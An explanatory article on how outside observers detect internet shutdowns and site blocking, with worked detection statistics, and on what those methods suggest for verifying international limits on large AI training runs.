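# What remote measurement of internet shutdowns and censorship teaches about verifying AI compute use

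## What does shutdown measurement look for, and what would AI verification look for?

University groups, companies and civil-society organizations measure internet shutdowns by detecting, from outside a country, that its networks have lost contact with the rest of the world. They do this quickly and without the government's consent. On January 8, 2026, amid protests in Iran, traffic from the country began to collapse at 16:30 UTC and fell by nearly 90% in the next half hour, the news site PPC Land reported, citing data from Cloudflare, a company that delivers web content worldwide. Georgia Tech's monitoring project IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis) recorded the drop starting at the same time, according to the Internet Society.

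Verification of AI compute is a younger field and has so far produced mostly proposals. It concerns the very large computations that create the most capable AI models. If states agree to limit or report those computations, each will want to know whether the others are complying, but they can't freely enter a rival's data centers to check. Shutdown measurement is a relevant comparison because outsiders can tell within minutes that a country has gone offline. The question is whether they could also tell that a large training run has started.

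### Addresses, routes and packets

Every device that is directly reachable on the internet has a numerical address. The older and still common format, IPv4, uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. Networks hold addresses in continuous ranges, and outage detection usually works with blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses that share their first 24 bits (engineers write "/24"). IODA probes 4.2 million such blocks at least once every ten minutes, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026). Those blocks contain about a quarter of all possible IPv4 addresses.

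Data crosses the internet in small packets, and each router on the way needs to know where to send them next. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which addresses can be reached through them, and the neighbours pass these announcements on. Announcing a route is separate from forwarding packets along it, so the announcement can remain after someone has blocked the traffic.

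*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that 80–88% of the country's IPv4 address ranges remained announced during its recent shutdowns, even though the national gateway was silently dropping the packets. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (2026) reports that announcements for IPv6, the newer address format, fell by 98.5% at 11:50 UTC on January 8, hours before traffic collapsed.

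Observers can collect such evidence through active or passive measurement. *Active and Passive Metrics and Methods (with Hybrid Types In-Between)* (Morton, 2016) gives the standard definitions. Active measurement sends packets for the purpose and observes what happens to them, while passive measurement relies only on traffic that would exist anyway. IODA uses both. It sends machines probes that request a reply, collects routing announcements, and monitors a network telescope, which is a range of unused addresses that nobody has a good reason to contact. Stray traffic from all over the world constantly reaches these addresses. If the stray traffic from one country stops, that country's machines may have lost their connection, according to APNIC's *IODA* (2024).

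An observer's results also depend on the vantage point, the place in the network from which they measure. IODA has about 500 routing monitors, according to its *Recent Outages (Last 24 hours)*. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka sent their probes from machines in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. All five locations were outside Iran, so the study could measure Iran's connection to the world but not the domestic network that the state keeps running during a shutdown.

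None of these signals shows its cause. An outage is any large loss of connection, and it is a shutdown if a government ordered it. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) calls the rest "spontaneous outages", which have causes such as cut cables, storms, power failures and botched updates. IODA's team acknowledges in the APNIC article that its system alone cannot determine why a connection failed. In blocking, the connection still works, but a censor interferes with particular sites or services. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the methods.

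### Why large training runs are large

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, which training adjusts over many steps. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the numbers should change, and then all the chips exchange and combine their results before the next step begins. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on data-center power supply, describes clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working in lockstep this way. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) points out that each step has to wait for the slowest chip, so one bad component holds up the whole run. The alternation between computing and exchanging results gives training a regular rhythm, called its cadence. In the clusters *EasyRider* describes, each cycle takes a few seconds, but the length varies between runs with model size, hardware and how the work is divided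 among the chips.

Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. It can also occupy enormous numbers of chips when many people use a model at once, but the chips exchange much less data with each other. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and influential design for checking rules on training, Shavit (2023) concludes from this that a forbidden model should be caught while it is being trained, because once it exists, its owner can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

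A rough calculation shows why training a large AI model takes so many chips. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and 40% of that capacity is put to use. A training run of 10^26 operations would take one chip about 7,900 years, but 30,000 chips a little over three months. With far fewer chips, the run would take years, and the model would be obsolete by the time it was finished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines "large-scale" computing as what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months.

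The figure of 10^26 comes from law. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later modifications as well as the original run, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP notes in its comparison of the two laws. On the assumptions above, 3,000 chips would reach 10^25 in the same three months. Both thresholds count the total operations used in training, regardless of speed. Lawmakers chose them because training compute is a usable, if crude, proxy for what a model can do, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues.

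A threshold that triggers paperwork is the mildest rule a verifier might have to check. Shavit also considers bans on certain training runs, prior approval, and conditions on the training data or the finished model's abilities. Baker and colleagues add halts to further development, limits on military models, and duties to share a model abroad. Many of these rules depend on what the data center's operator has declared to the verifier, who checks the declaration against the facts.

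### Four questions for a verifier

No single instrument can show whether someone is breaking the rule. That question includes at least four narrower ones, and evidence that settles one of them can be useless for another.

- Does a site exist? A data center is a building with a power supply and cooling equipment, and somebody may or may not know about it.
- Where are the chips? Ownership does not settle this. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but the facilities it located, in an effort aimed only at large sites, held 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report both figures.
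- What kind of work runs there? It could be training, inference, or something unrelated to AI such as a weather simulation.
- How much of it? A rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations needs a quantity, and the knowledge that some training took place will not supply one.

Baker and colleagues warn of "a large leap" between locating a data center and determining how it is used, which is the gap between the first two questions and the last two. Even full answers to all four questions would not be enough to check some rules. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so checking a rule about a model's purpose requires evidence from inside the computation.

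The questions also depend on whether the site is declared or hidden. At a declared site, the operator has told the verifier that the chips are there and what they do, so the first two questions are mostly answered and the verifier can ask for access, records or a meter on the power line. The verifier still has to establish whether the declared work actually ran and whether anything else ran beside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to show that a known cluster did no undeclared work, and explicitly leaves the search for unknown clusters to others. At a hidden site, the verifier has no declaration or access, so it has to start with the first question and rely on remote evidence alone.

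A verification regime needs both to monitor declared data centers and to search for hidden ones. An operator who means to cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of discovery, so Baker and colleagues think the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it on that route. Flawless meters in every declared data center would do little good if the operator could keep a second set of chips undetected in a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, because small facilities are hard to pick out among the many ordinary buildings they resemble.

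### What counts as a good detector

Internet monitors and AI verifiers both need to know how far to trust an alarm. In an invented example, a detector watches 1,000 data centers for a month and raises an alarm wherever it finds signs of a large training run.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run under way | 18 | 2 |
| No large training run | 49 | 931 |

The detection rate is the share of real events that the detector reports, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free observations in which it reports an event, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 18 of 67, or 27%. Despite the high detection rate and low false-alarm rate, an inspector who followed up every alarm would find nothing nearly three times out of four.

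The culprit is the rarity of the event. If p is the share of sites with a real event, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)).

If 200 of the 1,000 sites hosted large runs instead of 20, the same detector would reach a precision of 82%. In AI verification, p is likely to be small, because few sites will host large runs if most operators obey the ban. Most alarms will then be false unless f is even smaller.

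Interpreting the false-alarm rate also requires knowing what counts as an observation. A monitor that checks a country every ten minutes makes 52,560 checks a year, so one false alarm per thousand checks amounts to about one a week.

### A vanished signal and a hidden one

Shutdown measurement looks for the loss of a public signal, while AI verification would look for a training run, which adds activity that was never public. Most of the difficulty in carrying methods from one field to the other comes from this difference.

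Networks announce their routes because otherwise nobody could reach them, and many machines answer probes because the internet's protocols provide for it. An observer can therefore record a country's normal level of announcements and responses, then watch for a sudden drop. The government cannot easily prevent this, because the observer measures the same connection that the government wants to cut. It can mislead someone who watches only one signal, as happened when Iran's routes stayed announced during a shutdown, but it cannot shut down the internet and still let outsiders reach everyone.

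The chips in a training run exchange their results over cables inside the data center. No protocol requires them to announce anything publicly or respond to outside probes, and the run works just as well if no signal leaves the building. Outsiders can observe only by-products such as heat, electricity use and traffic on the building's external link. There is no public record of their levels before the run, and a rise in any of them has many possible innocent explanations.

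Missed events are another problem. IODA's algorithms missed the shutdown of mobile networks on Pakistan's election day in February 2024, and its team can count this as a miss because the Interior Ministry's order and other data confirm that it happened. Millions of people notice when their phones stop working, but a secret training run that no detector picks up may never come to light. The top right cell of the table would then stay empty, and nobody could calculate the detection rate. Tests with known training runs can partly fill the gap, but only for the kinds of concealment that the testers thought of.

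The size of AI compute helps the verifier. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* recommends checking compute largely because it is physical and bulky, while data and algorithms can be copied without trace. At a declared site, the parties can also agree to create the missing baseline. A verifier who has metered a data center for six months knows what an ordinary week there looks like. Nobody has that record for a hidden site, so the search has to start from whatever the building unavoidably emits.

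## How do outside observers detect an internet shutdown?

On the evening of January 27, 2011, amid protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered the country's networks to disconnect from the internet. In *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues reconstructed what happened from data that researchers were already collecting for other purposes. At 20:00 GMT, the world's routers had routes to 2,928 Egyptian address ranges. From 22:12, about 2,500 of those routes disappeared within 20 minutes, and by 23:30 only 176 were left. Egypt's networks had stopped announcing the rest.

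A second record came from a network telescope at the University of California San Diego that monitored 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses. Stray traffic from Egypt fell sharply at about 22:32 and was back to its earlier level by 10:00 on February 2, half an hour after the first routes returned. Much of this traffic came from PCs infected with Conficker, a worm that contacts random addresses to find new machines to infect.

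The stray traffic never quite fell to zero, partly because some address ranges had kept their routes. Dainotti and colleagues concluded that certain other networks could still send packets after they could no longer receive them. Withdrawing a route stops incoming traffic, but outgoing traffic continues unless someone filters it. Conficker kept scanning from those networks because the worm needs no instructions. Other infected Egyptian machines belonged to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that take orders from a remote controller. That botnet began a worldwide scan on January 31, but the Egyptian machines joined only after the shutdown ended, apparently because the order had not reached them earlier.

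In Libya, where protests broke out the same February, the two records differed. The state telecom company announced 12 of the country's 13 address ranges, so the government could cut the connection with very few changes. It did so on the nights of February 18 and 19. On the second night the routes vanished at 21:58 UTC and returned about an hour later, but the telescope received almost nothing from Libya until about 06:12 the next morning. An observer who watched only the routes would have recorded an outage of one hour instead of eight. Dainotti and colleagues think the censors used that hour to set up a firewall that dropped packets, and then restored the routes.

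During the third and longest Libyan shutdown, which began on March 3, every route stayed up while the stray traffic collapsed. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found the same method, blocking traffic while leaving routes up, in Iran 15 years later. The telescope data also contained a 90-minute gap on February 18, a few hours before the first shutdown, while all routes were up. This looks like a test of the firewall. Traffic from Libyan customers of a foreign satellite provider also fell during the shutdowns, although the provider never withdrew its route. The researchers suspect the government jammed the satellite signal.

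Active probing contributed little in 2011. Ark, one of the two probing projects whose data the researchers used, took about three days to probe every address block once. It therefore missed both of Libya's overnight shutdowns and detected only the long one.

### IODA's three signals

CAIDA, the San Diego research center that ran the telescope, turned this combination of sources into a permanent service. IODA began operating in 2016, and Dainotti took it to Georgia Tech in August 2021, according to CAIDA's *Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA)* and Bischof and colleagues. For each signal, IODA assigns addresses to countries, regions and network operators, computes a count for each of them every few minutes, and compares the count with its median over the recent past. The median is the middle value, so one short outage last week barely changes it. Bischof and colleagues give these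 alert rules:

| Signal | What IODA counts | Interval | An alert follows if the count drops below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Address blocks visible to at least half of the monitors | 5 minutes | 99% of the median of the previous 24 hours |
| Active probing | Address blocks that respond to probes | 10 minutes | 80% of the median of the previous 7 days |
| Telescope | Different source addresses that send stray traffic | 5 minutes | 25% of the median of the previous 7 days |

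For the routing signal, IODA uses only monitors that share nearly their whole routing table, which in practice means more than 400,000 IPv4 address ranges. A monitor that shared only part of its table would make the missing ranges look unreachable.

If a country's median were 10,000 on all three signals, an alert would follow at 9,899 visible blocks, 7,999 responding blocks or 2,499 telescope sources. The thresholds differ so much because the signals fluctuate by very different amounts when nothing is wrong. Routers announce their addresses whether or not anyone is using them, so a 1% loss is unusual. According to IODA's guide for activists and journalists, even a small drop in the routing signal can indicate a disruption. Responses to probes vary more, because people switch machines off and packets get lost.

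Telescope traffic varies most because it depends on which computers are infected or misconfigured and how many of them are running. It falls every night and every weekend, so a threshold of 80% would probably trigger false alerts at night. *Chocolatine* (Guillot, Fontugne and colleagues, 2019) explains that IODA used the 25% rule to avoid an overwhelming number of false alarms, and therefore missed many less severe outages.

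During a shutdown in Sudan on June 30, 2022, the routing and probing signals both dropped at 05:30 UTC and triggered alerts. The telescope signal also dropped enough for a person to see on the graph, but not enough to trigger an automatic alert.

IODA counts the sources that send traffic to the telescope instead of the packets they send, because a single machine can send an enormous number of packets. When an attacker floods a server with requests that carry forged sender addresses, the server replies to those addresses, some of which belong to the telescope. Dainotti and colleagues found two such attacks on Libyan machines in early 2011, each lasting more than a day at an estimated 30,000 packets a second. These replies can hide an outage in a graph of packets, but they add only one source per victim to IODA's count. Forged addresses can also make traffic seem to come from the wrong country,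 so IODA filters out packets whose sender addresses are likely forged.

IODA's team investigated alerts before recording outages in the dataset behind the 2023 paper. They required a large drop lasting several intervals in at least two signals at once. A drop in one signal was enough if an outside source, such as Cloudflare's outage center, confirmed the event. The signals fail for different reasons, so Bischof and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that two would show a false drop at the same time. For example, a broken route collector doesn't affect whether machines respond to probes.

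The team also looked at unrelated countries as a control group. If the same drop appeared on several continents, the likely cause was a problem with IODA's own equipment or data, so the team did not record an outage.

IODA has changed since then, so some of the percentages in the table may no longer apply. According to APNIC's 2024 article, the project now uses seasonal forecasts for signals with a daily rhythm, but it had not yet introduced them when Pakistan shut down its mobile networks that February. It also scores each outage by the gap between the expected and observed values, and multiplies the scores if several signals drop together. At country level, it has added data on the use of Google's services, which arrive at least two hours late and so mainly help confirm an outage afterwards.

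IODA also switched telescopes in January 2022. The new one, run by Merit Network, has about 500,000 addresses, compared with almost 17 million in the San Diego range. Neither the APNIC article nor IODA's *Unlocking Connectivity Insights*, which introduces a redesigned dashboard, gives new thresholds. The dashboard's designers do remind users to treat alerts as a starting point and to compare each signal with its normal pattern.

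### How many unanswered probes make an outage?

An unanswered probe is only weak evidence that a block of addresses has lost its connection. The probed address may have been unused at that moment, or the network may have lost the packet. *Trinocular*, by Quan, Heidemann and Pradkin, introduced the method on which IODA's probing is based. The method calculates how strongly each missing reply suggests that the block is offline, and keeps probing until the result is clear enough.

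Trinocular uses 16 scans of the whole IPv4 internet, made over about three years, to list the addresses in each block that have ever replied. It then uses the four latest scans to calculate the block's availability, A, which is the average share of the listed addresses that reply to a probe. If A is 0.5, a probe to a random address on the list has an even chance of getting a reply while the block is up.

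The system then holds a belief B, between 0 and 1, that the block is up. It sends one probe to a listed address every 11 minutes and updates the belief with Bayes' rule. If r is the chance that a dead block nevertheless replies, a silent probe changes the belief to

B′ = (1 − A)·B / ((1 − A)·B + (1 − r)·(1 − B)),

and a reply changes it to

B′ = A·B / (A·B + r·(1 − B)).

Each formula compares how well the two explanations predict the result. A live block fails to respond with probability 1 − A, and a dead one with probability 1 − r. The value of r is slightly above zero because a single router can keep responding after everything behind it has gone down.

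Trinocular declares a block down when its belief, B, falls below 0.1 and up when B rises above 0.9. In between, it sends extra probes, usually three seconds apart, until B crosses one of these thresholds. It keeps B between 0.01 and 0.99 because the formulas could not change a value of exactly 0 or 1.

Suppose that the belief starts at 0.9 and a dead block has a 1% chance of replying. The belief then falls as follows:

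| Silent probes in a row | Belief if half the addresses normally answer | Belief if a tenth normally answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.07 (down) | 0.82 |
| 15 | – | 0.68 |
| 47 | – | 0.09 (down) |

A belief of 0.9 that the block is up means odds of 9 to 1, and a belief of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, so the unanswered probes must reduce the odds by a factor of 81. Each unanswered probe multiplies the odds by (1 − A)/(1 − r). In the first block this is 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51, so seven probes are enough. In the second block it is 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, so 47 are needed.

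Quan and colleagues use a smaller r. They assume that one address out of 256 still responds and that 1% of packets get lost, which gives 0.99/256, or about 0.4%. With this value, the first block still needs seven probes, and the second needs 44.

Trinocular sends at most 15 probes to a block in each 11-minute round, one scheduled and up to 14 extra. Seven unanswered probes fit within that limit and take about 20 seconds. In the sparse block, 15 unanswered probes only lower the belief to 0.68, so Trinocular marks the block as uncertain. Even if the belief carried over between rounds, Trinocular would not send the 47th probe until the fourth round, more than half an hour after the first. In simulations, 15 probes were enough for every block with an availability above 0.3. Trinocular excludes blocks with an availability below 0.1 and blocks where fewer than 15 addresses have ever responded.

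A reply is much stronger evidence than silence. In the first block, a single reply multiplies the odds that the block is up by 0.5/0.01, or 50. Trinocular can still take a while to detect that a sparse block has come back up, because several probes in a row may go to vacant addresses. With an availability of 0.1, the probability that 15 probes in a row all miss is 0.9^15, or about 21%. Trinocular therefore sends extra probes to sparse blocks that it has classified as down.

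The limit of 15 probes is partly a courtesy to network operators, who complain about unwanted probes. The researchers keep a list of operators who have asked to be left alone. Trinocular adds an average of 19 packets an hour to a block's traffic, less than 1% of the 2,000 to 3,300 stray packets that even an unused block receives. Sending so few probes also lets one computer monitor 3.4 million blocks. However, Trinocular can miss an outage shorter than 11 minutes, because it can begin and end between two scheduled probes.

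The prober's own connection can also fail, which makes almost the whole internet appear to be down. If more than half of all blocks seem to disappear, Trinocular classifies the loss as a fault near the prober. Quan and colleagues also compared results from sites in Los Angeles, Colorado and Japan, because a block that is unreachable from one place can be reachable from another.

### Detection without probes

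Most of the internet doesn't reply to probes. Of the 14.5 million blocks with routes in July 2012, 8.6 million gave no reply, and only 3.4 million met Trinocular's requirements. By 2024, 5.1 million met them, according to *Durbin* (Enayet and Heidemann, 2024). Many of the silent blocks are in use. A firewall may discard probes from outside, and mobile devices usually ignore them, which is why Pakistan's mobile shutdown had so little effect on IODA's probing signal. Passive systems rely instead on outgoing traffic, because people behind a firewall still load web pages and their infected computers still scan the internet.

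Chocolatine applies the idea to a network telescope. Guillot and colleagues object that IODA's 25% rule uses the same threshold at all hours, so a serious drop at a busy hour can stay above a threshold set for quiet hours. Their system instead forecasts how many sources should appear at each time of the week.

Chocolatine first takes ten weeks of data, divides them into five two-week periods and calculates the median of the five at each point. This produces two typical weeks without gaps, outliers or old outages. It then subtracts from each value the one recorded a week earlier, which removes the daily and weekly rhythm. It feeds the differences into a standard statistical model, which predicts each one from recent differences and recent forecasting errors. Chocolatine tries several versions of the model for each country or network and keeps the one with the smallest error on a later stretch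 of data. It then calculates a range around each forecast that should contain 99.5% of normal values, and reports an outage if the observed count falls below that range.

The severity of the drop is

d = (forecast − observed) / (forecast − lower limit),

and d is greater than 1 whenever the count is below the range. Suppose that the forecast for a Tuesday afternoon is 1,000 sources, the lower limit is 850, and only 600 appear. Then d = 400/150, or about 2.7, and Chocolatine raises an alarm. If the weekly median were 700, IODA's older rule would do nothing until the count fell below 175.

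Once an outage begins, Chocolatine feeds its own forecasts back into the model in place of the observed values. Otherwise the outage would soon become part of the model's baseline. On the Egyptian telescope data from 2011, Chocolatine found the start of the shutdown without human help. The botnet's scan made the count unusually high for several days after the connection returned, but Chocolatine ignores such peaks because an outage can only lower the count.

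Guillot and colleagues cite earlier work that found stray traffic from every country except three, each with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and from more than half of all separately run networks. For over 90% of countries, the median gap between observations was under a minute. Smaller places can send too little traffic to be useful. APNIC's article omits the telescope signal from its graph of Vanuatu's 2023 cyclones because the traffic from there is too sparse.

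Content-delivery networks have much more data to work with. They keep copies of websites and apps on servers near the users, and the servers log each request. Phones and computers contact these servers even when nobody is using them, for instance to look for updates. Enayet and Heidemann describe a method, published by Richter and colleagues in 2018, that uses these logs to estimate how much activity to expect from each block and looks for hours in which it disappears. The method covers about 2 million blocks, including some behind firewalls, but needs an hour of data to detect an outage. Only the company has the full logs, so outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish.

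Enayet and Heidemann built a system called Durbin, which can detect outages from the traffic to any service that many networks contact. They tested it on a network telescope and on B-Root, one of the 13 root servers of the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. B-Root receives about 700 million queries a day from about 7 million places. Most come from servers that look up names for many users, and those servers keep sending queries as long as their network is connected.

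The calculation resembles Trinocular's, but each observation is a period of time instead of a probe. For each address, Durbin uses the last two days of traffic to estimate the probability that at least one packet arrives within a given period, usually five minutes. If nothing arrives, Durbin lowers its estimate of the probability that the address is reachable. For example, if an address normally sends something in 90% of periods and the estimate starts at 0.95, one silent period lowers it to 0.66 and a second to 0.16, well below the 0.6 at which Durbin classifies an address as unreachable. Durbin classifies the whole block as down only when every address in it appears unreachable, since one active machine shows that the block has a connection.

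A quiet address may be silent for five minutes by chance, so Durbin checks less active blocks over 25 minutes. In tests, it could check 600,000 blocks for outages in five-minute periods and another 400,000 in the longer ones. Trinocular covers far more blocks, but each of its rounds takes more than twice as long as Durbin's five-minute periods.

Passive methods also work for IPv6. A prober can try every IPv4 address, but IPv6 has far too many, and many devices deliberately use addresses that are hard to guess. Passive data includes the addresses of devices that send traffic, and Durbin reported outages for 15,000 IPv6 blocks. IPv6 coverage mattered less in 2011, when observers could see just one main IPv6 range in Egypt. That range stayed up throughout the shutdown, probably because the people carrying out the order overlooked it.

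Durbin learns from only two days of history, so if an outage lasts longer than that, the history contains only silence and the outage disappears from the results. Enayet and Heidemann say that most detection systems have trouble with long outages and generally need outside information to distinguish them from a lasting change in how people use the addresses.

### Why silence carries information

All of these methods depend on machines that respond or send traffic by default, often without their owners' knowledge. One machine going offline is very weak evidence of a shutdown, since someone may have closed a laptop, but individual habits can't explain thousands of machines in one country going offline within the same five minutes.

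The observer also needs a stable baseline and has to keep it up to date. IODA's routing rule uses data from the previous 24 hours, Chocolatine uses ten weeks, and Trinocular's list of addresses draws on about three years. If people stop using part of a block and Trinocular still uses the old availability figure, it gives each unanswered probe too much weight and reports a false outage. Quan and colleagues therefore update their figures about every two months.

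In Trinocular's formula, an unanswered probe lowers the belief that a block is up only because a live block is more likely to answer than a dead one. If A equaled r, live and dead blocks would be equally likely not to answer, and no number of unanswered probes would change the belief. An outsider probing the chips in a closed data center would have the same problem, because the chips don't answer whether they are training a model or idle.

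## How do observers detect the blocking of particular sites?

On February 13, 2023, a volunteer's device in Pakistan tested access to the website of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle for the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI). The device found the correct address and reached the server, but the connection broke off as soon as it sent the site's name. OONI concluded that the network appeared to be blocking the site, though it advised looking at many more tests before relying on that conclusion.

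Outage detectors miss it when a provider blocks a single site, because the network stays up. The observer sees only a failed connection, which could also be caused by an overloaded server, weak Wi-Fi or a site that blocks foreign visitors. Providers in the same country often block different sites, and a block can be detected only when somebody requests the blocked site. Observers therefore have to decide in advance what to test and where. Most start from lists of sensitive sites compiled by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

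### One OONI test, step by step

OONI's volunteers run a free app on their own phones and computers. OONI's *Web Connectivity* describes how the app tests a website:

1. The app identifies the device's name server, the machine that translates site names into addresses. Its location matters. One test from Australia showed the BBC as blocked because the device was using a Russian name server.
2. It asks the name server for the site's addresses.
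3. It tries to connect to those addresses.
4. If the site uses encryption, the app negotiates an encrypted connection. The first message normally includes the site's name in readable form, so a censor on the path can read it too.
5. It requests the page.

A control server on an uncensored network requests the same site, and OONI compares the two sets of results.

| Step | Possible sign of blocking | Innocent explanation |
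|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The addresses differ from the control's | The site has servers in several regions, and each user gets the nearest |
| Connection | It fails for the volunteer and works for the control | The volunteer's network is unstable |
| Encryption | The connection breaks or times out after the device names the site | The network or server failed at that moment |
| Page | The status code differs, or the length, headers and title all differ | The site shows different pages in different countries |

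The control server provides a matched control, a second measurement that should differ from the first only in the factor under test, which here is the network. If the site is down for everyone, the control fails too, so the volunteer's failure is not evidence of censorship. The match is imperfect because the control server is also in a different place and usually has a steadier connection. These differences cause most of the false alarms in the table.

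OONI calls a suspicious difference an anomaly. It confirms a block only if the result matches a known fingerprint that its staff have reviewed. The fingerprint can be a block page, which tells users that the provider has blocked the site, or an address that censors are known to use. In March 2023, a name server in Iran gave Instagram's address as 10.10.34.35, a private address that cannot belong to Instagram. That address hosts Iran's block page, so OONI could confirm the block automatically.

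Most real blocks remain classed as anomalies rather than confirmed, because a broken connection looks much the same whatever the cause. OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship* (2026) reports that block pages have become less common as encryption has spread. Censors now often interfere with the encrypted connection itself, and the user sees only a generic error.

Analysts therefore look for repeated failures. A single failure among many successful tests on the same network is probably a false alarm, but the same failure in every test probably isn't. OONI's newer software also estimates the probability that a site is blocked, down or working normally on a given network.

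The project has collected more than 3 billion measurements since 2012, but coverage depends on what volunteers choose to test. Some volunteers may also submit false data, either deliberately or because their installation is faulty. OONI's *Year in Review* describes a credential system, not yet fully deployed, that would let a device prove a long record of participation without revealing its owner.

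### Asking other people's name servers

Remote methods don't need volunteers because they use machines that already respond to queries from anyone, such as some name servers. *Global Measurement of DNS Manipulation* (Pearce, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes Iris, a system that queries these servers for the addresses of sensitive sites and looks for false answers.

The researchers found 4.2 million open name servers but used only 6,564 that seemed to belong to network infrastructure, because queries through a home router could get its owner into trouble. Over two days in January 2017, they sent 14.5 million queries about 2,330 site names. They also queried three names of their own, for which they knew the correct answers, and discarded the 202 name servers that answered incorrectly.

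The main difficulty comes from content-delivery networks, which give users in different regions different addresses for the same site. Iris compares each answer with those from four control name servers and accepts it if the address matches, belongs to the same network operator, or leads to the same page. Iris also accepts an address if the server there presents a valid certificate for the site. A certificate is a digital document from an authority that browsers trust, showing that a server is entitled to use a name. A censor can redirect users to its own server but normally can't obtain a valid certificate for someone else's site.

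Iris accepted about 80% of the answers as legitimate by comparing addresses, and about 90% by comparing network operators. By checking for valid certificates, it accepted 38% when it contacted the server without naming the site and 55% when it named the site.

An observer who treated every unfamiliar address as manipulation would have flagged about 2.7 million of the 13.6 million usable answers. With all its checks, Iris flagged 41,778, or 0.31%. If those checks were right, more than 98% of the observer's flags would have been false.

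The generous rule also misses some censorship. A censor could escape detection by returning a wrong address from the real site's own network. Pearce and colleagues also excluded answers that a site did not exist. Providers in Pakistan use these answers for blocking, but some delivery networks give them in normal operation.

Satellite, which came out a year before Iris, handles delivery networks differently, by finding groups of sites that share servers and using the overlap in their addresses to tell normal hosting from interference. A later system, CERTainty, relies on certificates and has measured manipulation through thousands of name servers in 102 countries, according to a research summary by Lantern, a maker of software for getting around censorship.

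### Naming a blocked site to an unrelated server

Many censors read the site name in a request and ignore where the request is going. The tools Quack and Hyperquack exploit this. Quack uses echo servers, which send back whatever they receive. The observer sends an echo server a web request that names a sensitive site. If the same text comes back, no filter on the path has reacted. If a block page comes back or the connection breaks, a filter probably reacted to the name.

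Hyperquack does the same with ordinary web servers, which normally give a predictable response when someone asks for a site they don't host. Censored Planet, the observatory that runs Hyperquack, regularly uses about 30,000 of these servers in 191 countries.

In both cases, the observer also sends the same server a request with a harmless name. Hyperquack uses this request to test whether the network and server work, whereas OONI requests the same site through another network to test whether the site works. The harmless request also helps the observer distinguish blocking from a shutdown. During a shutdown in Belarus, failed control measurements rose roughly tenfold in a day, according to Lantern. Without the controls, the shutdown would have looked like the blocking of individual sites.

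In *Censored Planet*, Sundara Raman, Shenoy and colleagues combined these tools into one platform. In its first 20 months it made 21.8 billion measurements and initially flagged about 1.5 billion of them as blocked, according to Lantern. The researchers then grouped similar response pages together and identified about 500 million of the flagged results, or a third, as false positives.

Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by sending test requests to their own server, so that they know the correct response in advance. *Understanding the Practices of Global Censorship* presents Disguiser, a system that does this. Across 58 million measurements from 177 countries, it had a false-positive rate of one in a million and missed no blocks. If that rate applies to every measurement, about 58 were false alarms, compared with 292,000 detected cases of blocking. However, the requests never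 go to the real site, so this method can't detect blocking of the site's address.

### Testing 20 million anomalies again

*The WorldWideBlock Toolkit* (Riedler, Ververis and Bajpai, 2026) used remote tests to identify which OONI anomalies came from network operators. An anomaly can also come from a parental filter in the volunteer's home or from the site's own defenses. The researchers took more than 20 million anomalies from September 2024 to February 2025. For those that did not involve name lookups, they sent requests naming the same sites to echo and web servers in the volunteers' networks. These requests bypassed both the home filter and the real site, so if they failed too, the network operator was the likely cause.

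The researchers put the total at more than 500 million remote measurements. Nearly 486 million went to echo and web servers, and 0.6% of those suggested censorship. To check the apparent block pages, Riedler and colleagues compared them with Censored Planet's collection of known ones:

| Evidence of a block page | Share that matched a known block page |
|---|---|
| An echo server returned different text | 95% |
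| A web server returned an unusual page | 58% |
| A name server gave an address with the wrong certificate | 86% |
| A name server gave an unfamiliar address with a web page but no certificate | 24% |

Echo servers did better because they should return text unchanged, so any change is suspicious. Ordinary web servers sometimes respond inconsistently to requests for sites they don't host, and some sit behind a company's own filter. The figures are only a rough guide to accuracy because a real block page counts as unconfirmed if it is missing from the collection.

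Name lookups were harder to repeat. Of the 32,217 name servers that the researchers tried, 97% were unreachable from outside, so for most lookups they had to rely on answers that OONI had already recorded.

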